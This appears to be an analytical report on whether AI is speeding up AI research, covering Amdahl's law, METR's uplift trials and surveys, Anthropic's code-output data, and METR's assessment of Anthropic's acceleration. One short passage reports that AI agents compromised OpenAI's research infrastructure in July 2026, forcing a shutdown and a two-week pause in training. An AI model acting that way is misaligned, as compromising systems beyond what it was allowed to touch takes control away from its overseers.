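The time saved may matter more than the 14 per cent because it could recur with every chip. Suppose a new design takes three years and AI shortens one year of that work to five months. The total falls to two years and five months, and if each generation improves on the last by as much as before, hardware progress speeds up by about a quarter. A much bigger effect would require AI to shorten the other two years as well, so Amdahl's law applies here too. But companies develop several generations at once, so faster design might bring every chip forward by seven months without shortening the gap between generations. Manufacturing adds delay, so most of the effect on training would come years after the design work.

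AI may help sooner with the software for new chips. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise Google's kernel from several months of engineering to days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published with the paper, gives the original time as only "weeks". If a new chip ran 20 per cent below its potential for the first four months of a two-year life, while engineers tuned the kernels, tuning them in a few days instead would recover about 3 per cent of the chip's lifetime computing. A company would gain this again with each new type of chip for which engineers would otherwise have needed those months.

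### Ceilings and growth spurts

Amdahl's law also explains the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI improves only one of two processes that training needs. If A₂ is the efficiency of the process that AI improves, and A₁ that of the other:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A 1 per cent gain in A₂ raises overall efficiency by A/A₂ per cent, which is the second process's share of total resource use. Each improvement to that process shrinks its share. Google's kernel fell from 5.3 per cent of training time to about 4.4 per cent after a 23 per cent speedup, so a second speedup of the same size would save only 0.8 per cent of training time.

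Once AI has made the second process very cheap, overall efficiency would keep accelerating only if each 1 per cent gain in A₂ raised the flow of further improvements to A₂ by more than 2 per cent. In Jones's equation this requires a β below −1, which means that ideas get much easier to find as the process improves. Evidence from other industries indicates that ideas get harder to find.

Rapid improvement can end when a system nears a limit, such as a chip's maximum speed, even if AI is working on the part that uses the most resources. AutoKernel's rule of stopping at 90 per cent of peak is sensible for this reason. Speculative decoding has a different limit, since even a very good draft model can't guess every token the large model would choose.

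If AI helps most where results are easy to check, some of the most impressive early results come from areas with little room for further gains. It would then be a mistake to extrapolate from several good years of kernel results.

### Work without a nearby ceiling

Improvements to architectures, data and training methods have no apparent limit comparable to the one on kernel improvements. Some algorithms have become more efficient by orders of magnitude, and Patel and Han found a twelvefold gain from better data alone. If AI starts to speed up progress in these areas before kernel improvements run out, overall progress need not stall.

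AI already does some of this work. The experiments on OpenAI's draft model covered architecture and training, although the model was small and its performance easy to measure. Clark describes a small Anthropic project in which a team of AI agents beat a human-designed baseline on a problem in supervising AI systems, but the methods have not yet carried over to a production model. Novikov and his co-authors suggest training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, so that the next model starts with abilities that now require a long search. They regard this as a natural next step but have not reported doing it.

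OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding's share of its research compute had risen 100-fold in six months, which means it doubled about every 27 days. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI, finds a similar pace in the value of researchers' agent use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agreement makes the figure more believable, but both measures describe how much computing the agents use, which is an input to research. The share also cannot exceed 100 per cent. If coding now took 10 per cent of research compute, its share could grow at this pace for only about three more months, whatever happened to the pace of research.

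According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This ratio measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest use of agents in January and grew further by August. Helping with technical problems and monitoring training runs also grew a lot, while high-level planning remained a tiny part of their use.

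Technical help is the use most clearly linked to infrastructure. OpenAI researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues' experiments. If agents now fix crashed jobs that used to wait for an engineer, chips should stand idle less often. But OpenAI gives no figures for idle time, and fewer questions could mean that researchers now ask an agent first and wait just as long.

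### What the companies leave out

All the production figures come from the companies that built the systems, and companies choose which results to publish. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve beat the best known answer on about 20 per cent of more than 50 mathematics problems and matched it on about 75 per cent. For infrastructure, the company described four successes but did not say how many other attempts there had been, so the average gain across all attempts could be much smaller.

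Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the infrastructure gains impressive but thinks Google gave too little information to evaluate them in depth. Davis also asks, mainly about the mathematical results, how much human time and computing they took and how many attempts with different settings failed. These questions matter at least as much for infrastructure. A 1 per cent saving on a training run that costs 48 million dollars, as in the opening example, is worth 480,000 dollars. If each test takes 100 chip-hours at two dollars an hour, 2,400 tests would cost as much. Google's kernel tests were probably far cheaper, and the company can reuse the rule in later runs, but nobody outside Google can calculate the return without the actual costs.

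These optimisations may also take more human effort than the announcements suggest. In 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments "in a matter of hours", but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts put in significant effort over many months. They had to discover constraints they had not thought to write down and adjust the scoring until it led to valid solutions. Infrastructure problems may be easier to specify, since running time is an obvious score, but engineers still have to decide which inputs to test and which side effects to rule out.

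OpenAI reports its successes with GPT-5.6 Sol but not how many of the rewritten kernels failed or what the hundreds of experiments cost. It does disclose that its median researcher's overall use of agents would cost a customer over 600 dollars a day, which comes to about 150,000 dollars over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

AI agents can also cause delays. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. At threefold yearly growth, two weeks is about four times as long as the time gained from Google's 1 per cent saving. The comparison overstates the loss, because other research continued and the company used some of the computing to test its new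 safeguards.

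## Studies of how much AI speeds up researchers

OpenAI's figures on agent hours and costs measure how much its researchers use AI. They do not measure uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what a person or team produces, because that depends on how long the same work would have taken without AI. A randomised trial can estimate uplift by randomly assigning which tasks each person does with AI and which without.

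### Slower with AI, but feeling faster

The best-known trial of this kind tested the tools of early 2025, so its result is now mostly of historical interest. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

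Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They therefore overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119/80). They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were misjudging AI in particular. Outside experts were further off. Economists forecast a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

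Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They also knew the code so well that the AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A lot of research code is new and short-lived, so the trial may be weak evidence of how AI affects work on a researcher's experiment scripts. The projects in the trial are more like the large shared codebase that a company uses to train its models.

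### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In an update, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took the returning developers by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent, and the interval also included zero.

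METR regards these figures as very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will measure no speedup.

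METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long any single task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". The missing developers and tasks are mostly those that AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one.

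Studies can avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI by letting everyone use it and varying the model. METR did this in its pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. It assigned the models at random, and participants could not choose easier tasks. People worked 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, but the task was to shorten a program's running time, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

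### What people report about themselves

Surveys are cheaper and reach more people, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. When asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3×. Three questions about the value of their work, such as how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to replace them, had median answers between 1.4× and 2×.

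The gain in speed can differ from the gain in value because people take on tasks that AI has made quick. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website with AI. If the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without AI, which is a 3.9-fold gain in speed. But the academic would never have made the site by hand, and it may be worth very little.

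The value figures may still be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both were overstating their gains.

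Anthropic's staff report larger gains. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people from Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Anthropic also gave the results in the model's system card (the technical report on its abilities and risks). The wording should exclude projects like the academic's website, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including those they took up because of AI. Anthropic itself expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

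Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a literal fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI tools if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour. According to the post's full title, its author would "radically shorten" their AI timelines if the gain were real. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk raised a similar doubt about an earlier Anthropic survey on Claude Opus 4.5, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2× and a mean above 3×. In comments that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, Wijk suspected that the figures were inflated, but thought Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

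### METR's criticism of the survey evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May 2026, METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own trial had also shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which matters with fewer than 20 participants.

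METR also objected to the logic of asking whether the model could fully automate research, as Anthropic had done, because AI could speed up research a great deal before that point. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

The later poll of 130 people addresses the complaint about sample size, but not the one about people's judgement. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the employees. By November, METR was less reassured about the trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judges the catastrophic risk low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration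 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead assesses uplift through the growth in the models' capability.

### Eight times as much code

Records of finished work do not rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. According to Anthropic, its engineers added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

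Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. The company also describes the figure once as an average and once as the typical engineer's output, but a few people who merge huge amounts of code could raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output much.

Other measures of output estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had language models judge the merged changes of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. The models estimated that in the second quarter of 2026, the changes would have taken an experienced engineer over 24 hours without AI on 8 per cent of the days when someone contributed, up from 2 per cent a year before. METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,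 and found that it had cut the time spent on those tasks by factors of 1.5 to 13. Both results are upper limits on how much AI sped up the work, because without it these people would have built less, or built something simpler.

More code also means more to check. *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individuals were still producing more, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output.

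### What eightfold code implies for research

Writing code is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to work out how much faster research becomes when people produce eight times as much code and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest version:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Kwa sets β, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, at one half. If code output rises by a factor of M while other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8, this is 8^½ = 2.83, which is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

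Code and other research work may not combine as smoothly as this calculation assumes. If good ideas are the bottleneck, eight times the code could add almost nothing to progress. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with the production function that economists use for labour and compute, except that σ now measures how easily extra code can replace other research work.

| σ | Gain in code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
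|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The uplift depends little on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding as coding gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then require coding to become enormously faster, which would free nearly half of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of the day on it, so a much smaller gain per hour would produce the same increase. The two effects coincidentally almost cancel when output rises by a factor near e², or 7.4. Kwa considers the first row implausible, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 per cent of their time coding.

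The result depends much more on β, which Kwa chose by asking people what seemed reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 per cent.

### Does all the code count?

AI may also speed up work on routine code more than work on important code. When Kwa assumes a large difference, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

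A more serious problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without access to AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa replies that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Wordiness can't explain much of the later rise to 5.8 and then 8 times unless the newer models are much wordier.

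Some of the new code does useful things that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they were probably worth far less than four years of work. Kwa gives another example, of colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method just to check one result.

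These discounts multiply, so if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly useless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift falls to about 1.6.

The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way is best for research, so people's choice to write the extra code counts as partial evidence that the code is valuable. This evidence is weak. Developers in the 2025 trial were free to ignore AI but mostly used it even though it slowed them down, perhaps because coding with AI is more fun.

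However, Kwa assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic has some evidence of such help. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course in a session with Claude, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5's. But for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. So AI may catch some mistakes without yet matching a good researcher's judgement.

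Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and notes that others at METR disagree. The evidence seems consistent with an uplift between 1.5 and 3. Anthropic could narrow this range by measuring how its researchers spend their time and how wordy their code has become.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Software progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because they still share the same chips. Kwa uses Greenblatt's equation, which has exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a doubling. In Greenblatt's equation, a doubling requires an uplift of about 3.5.

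On the central figures from the capability data, software also accounts for only a little over half of frontier progress, and more training compute accounts for the rest. The table shows the effect at each step, assuming that AI does not boost the other inputs. The last row starts from the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, at which a 5-point gain takes 4.3 months.

| Step | All code counts | Code is 1.83 times as wordy | Code is 1.5 times as wordy and half is useless |
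|---|---|---|---|
| Useful code per person | 8× | 4.4× | 2.7× |
| Speed of researchers | 2.8× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| Rate of software progress | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Rate of frontier progress | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Time for a 5-point gain | 3.0 months | 3.4 months | 3.7 months |

An eightfold increase in code thus shortens the interval by at most 30 per cent. Even 30 per cent is too high as a forecast, because AI was already helping during part of the period used to calculate the 4.3-month figure. If ideas get harder to find, the gain is also temporary. When research effort normally grows threefold a year, a one-off 1.77-fold increase equals about six months of growth.

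Software progress would speed up more if the other inputs grew too. Kwa calculates that if experiment compute rose eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, software progress would be 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. On a logarithmic scale, the added compute would account for just over half of that increase.

AI that works on infrastructure can raise the compute term as well as the labour term. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two to three days. This saved the engineer's time and may also have returned many chips to use sooner. If such help let a company run 20 per cent more experiments on the same chips, the 1.77 in the first column would become 1.92.

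### From uplift to elasticity

The feedback-loop models depend on how much research effort rises with each further gain in capability, not on the uplift itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each ECI point must add 15 per cent to research effort for progress to sustain itself. The fourfold figure from Anthropic's poll implies about 9 per cent.

Calculating this number takes two measurements made in the same way at different times, because a single study comparing work with and without AI measures the level of uplift, not its change. If people always overstate their uplift by a factor of 1.5, dividing one measurement by the other also cancels that error. The error remains in the 9 per cent figure, which assumes that uplift started from nothing. Correcting for it would reduce the fourfold gain to 2.7-fold and the 9 per cent to about 6 per cent.

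The other studies allow similar rough calculations if capability rises by 14 points a year:

| Evidence | Change in output per person | Rise per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trials, early to late 2025, returning developers in the second | 1.45× | 4–5% |
| METR's survey, value of work, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5× | 3% |
| Anthropic's merged code, late 2025 to spring 2026, by Kwa's simple formula | 1.8× | 9% |

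The trial figure is probably too low because of the missing tasks, but its confidence intervals include no change. The survey figure relies on respondents' memory of the year before. They expect their uplift to grow only from 2× to 2.5× by March 2027, or less than 2 per cent per point of capability, whereas Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to strengthen. The code figure would rise if code became wordier, and Anthropic's staff use models before their release, so the gain in capability behind the figure may not have been 7 points.

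All three estimates are of people's output, which is only part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, people would have to become 29 per cent more productive with each ECI point to raise research effort by 15 per cent, and none of the estimates is close to that.

METR's comparison of two models on a fixed task comes closest to measuring the right quantity because it changes only the model. Its 1.8-fold speed-up would meet the 29 per cent requirement if the two models were no more than about 2.3 ECI points apart, or two months of progress at the current rate. But one optimisation task cannot represent all research, so METR would have to repeat the experiment on work that is hard to check, such as choosing which experiment to run, and weight the results by the time researchers spend on each kind of work.

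## Whether capability progress has already accelerated

If AI is making researchers more productive, capability should by now be rising faster than before. On November 5, 2026, METR published an unusually detailed attempt to check this at one company, Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

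The records METR worked from included models that Anthropic never released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. Outsiders see only a model's launch, and by then it may already have been helping to build its successor. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

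Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could speed up other developers. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

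### About twice the old rate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI points and ECI points are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. METR uses October 2025 as the date and gets a ratio of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval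 1.5 to 2.8).

The newer slope is about 29 points a year, the figure *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses when discussing METR's graph, so the older slope must have been about 15. The table converts METR's ratios into the time needed for a 5-point gain. For simplicity, it keeps the old rate fixed, although the alternative analyses would change that rate too.

| Analysis | Ratio to the old rate | Time for a 5-point gain |
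|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 1 | 3.9 months |
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 3.6 months |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 2.8 months |
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 2.1 months |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 1.4 months |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

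The figure of 1.4 is also a problem. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests it may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the tuning explanation is right, 1.9 is probably the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

The estimate has risen with newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7 in a card for one of its Haiku models. The increase looks like continuing acceleration, but a trend line fitted to one year of scores can also shift a lot when a few points are added.

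### Anthropic's own threshold

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

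The number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its review of the August report, METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

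METR's ratio and the policy's ratio have different denominators. METR compares the present with one 19-month period, part of which was rather slow for Anthropic. The ratio could be lower if measured against the fastest sustained rate.

### How much of the change is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement. The company's staff disagreed about the cause. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another favoured an explanation that appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

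An 80 per cent share of the acceleration means that AI multiplies Anthropic's present rate by less than 1.9. The rate has risen by 0.9 times its old level, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72. Without this contribution the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one, and a 5-point gain would take 3.3 months. AI therefore shortens the interval from 3.3 months to 2.1, which is a 1.6-fold speed-up. (Any help from AI before October 2025 is already part of the old rate.)

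For now, AI mostly assists human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

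Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the company's overall progress.

Effective compute grows through better software and more training compute, but only the software part has sped up. If software used to supply a share s of the growth, and overall progress becomes k times as fast, software progress must become

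1 + (k − 1)/s

times as fast. With k = 2, a share of two thirds gives 2.5 and a share of one half gives 3. This matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research effort is labour^½ × compute^½. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is a factor of 4 to 9.

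Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic still hires at roughly the old pace, so AI's uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new rate of progress. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months of this is around 10, equivalent to every researcher doing everything, including thinking, reading and typing, ten times as fast. In informal Slack polls, staff put their speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average, but METR treats those polls as very loose evidence.

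The result of the first step depends on software's share of progress. The capability data discussed earlier put that share at 54 per cent, which gives 2.9, well within Cotra's range. The MMLU-Pro data put it at 28 per cent, which gives 4.6, and the required uplift would be the square of that, 21. But if software's share is 54 per cent and AI accounts for only 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI is making software progress about twice as fast as it would otherwise be. That requires an uplift of 4 before ideas get harder to find.

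The squaring step is also sensitive to the exponent on labour. Greenblatt's equation uses a slightly larger exponent than Cotra does, while the spending records suggest a smaller one.

| Exponent on labour | Uplift needed for 2× software progress | Uplift needed for 3× |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's equation) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.41 (upper limit from Anthropic's 2025 budget) | 5.4 | 15 |
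| 0.25 (MiniMax's budget) | 16 | 81 |

The last step may understate the uplift required. Suppose software progress runs at 2.5 times its normal pace for six months. That covers 15 months of normal progress, so the remaining ideas are as hard to find as they would normally have been nine months later. Research effort normally grows about threefold a year, or 2.3-fold in nine months, to keep up as ideas get harder. To sustain the faster pace, effort must therefore be 2.5 × 2.3 = 5.7 times its normal level. If labour has to supply all of this, the uplift must be 5.7², or about 32. The same calculation with a doubling of software progress gives 12. Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore near the low end of what the standard model implies.

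Estimates based on productivity evidence are lower than all of these figures. Kwa used Anthropic's merged code to estimate an uplift of about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. To reach 10 by October, the uplift would have had to grow by about 12 per cent per AECI point, more than any of the earlier estimates. Kwa counted only the help from coding agents, so the true starting point could have been higher. But if the uplift is nearer 4 than 10, either AI explains less of the doubling than METR thinks, the doubling itself is smaller or more recent, or ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than assumed in the model.

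### What a doubling would mean for the feedback loop

Labour sped up while compute kept growing at its old rate, so the assessment has some bearing on whether a shortage of compute holds back research. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, which would rule out the 2.5- to 3-fold rise in Cotra's calculation. An elasticity of 0.71 would allow that rise, because the ceiling would be 5.7-fold.

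Davidson (2026) similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, a view Davidson always considered more plausible. The result also doesn't test how well AI would do on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the details.

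Davidson adds that the result still matters even if AI did not speed up the research, because the same effort must then be producing more progress than before, which strengthens a different link in the feedback loop. Davidson considers the result clear evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

Cotra's figure is still well below what the earlier test requires for self-sustaining acceleration. If the uplift rose from 2 to 10 in a year when Anthropic gained 29 points, people became about 6 per cent more productive with each point, while the test requires about 29 per cent. This comparison assumes that AECI and ECI points are roughly the same size. They would have to differ about fivefold to close the gap, which seems unlikely.

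### The reasoning break, a year late?

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). The industry's frontier on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In the data for individual companies, this change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's trend did not change. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025 and is visible in the public ECI without any internal data. It looks much like the 2024 break, with one straight line before it and another, about twice as steep, after it.

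Nobody credits the 2024 break to coding agents, because they were not good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether agents are needed to explain the 2025 break, which could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching Anthropic later than OpenAI. Each company's pace has doubled once, and Anthropic has now overtaken OpenAI, but the pace of the frontier as a whole has not doubled twice.

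This explanation accounts for the size of the break and for the absence of a second one across the industry, but it fits the timing less well. Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, about eight months before the break. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training later, which is possible but which outsiders cannot check.

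METR's finding about training compute does not rule it out either, because a company can change its methods a great deal by moving chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning while its total training compute grows as before. METR saw compute figures for each kind of training, so it may have been able to test this, but the results are not public.

METR thinks that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. For this to fit a single straight line, AI's contribution must have grown at about the rate at which the other factors faded, which would be something of a coincidence, though the scores are noisy enough to hide a bend. If new training methods caused the break, the slope should stay the same or flatten as those methods mature, whereas if AI is now the main cause, the slope should get steeper with each better model.

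### A larger family of models

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, scored far above its predecessors in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, estimates that the gain since Claude Opus 4.6 amounted to more than eight months of progress in two months. A larger model can produce a jump like this without any change in the underlying rate of progress.

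A single jump in scores can easily look like acceleration. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, plus a one-off jump of 6 points halfway through the year. The best-fitting straight line through that year's scores rises by 24 points a year, 1.6 times the underlying rate. The estimate falls back towards 15 as more models are released, if scores keep rising at the old rate.

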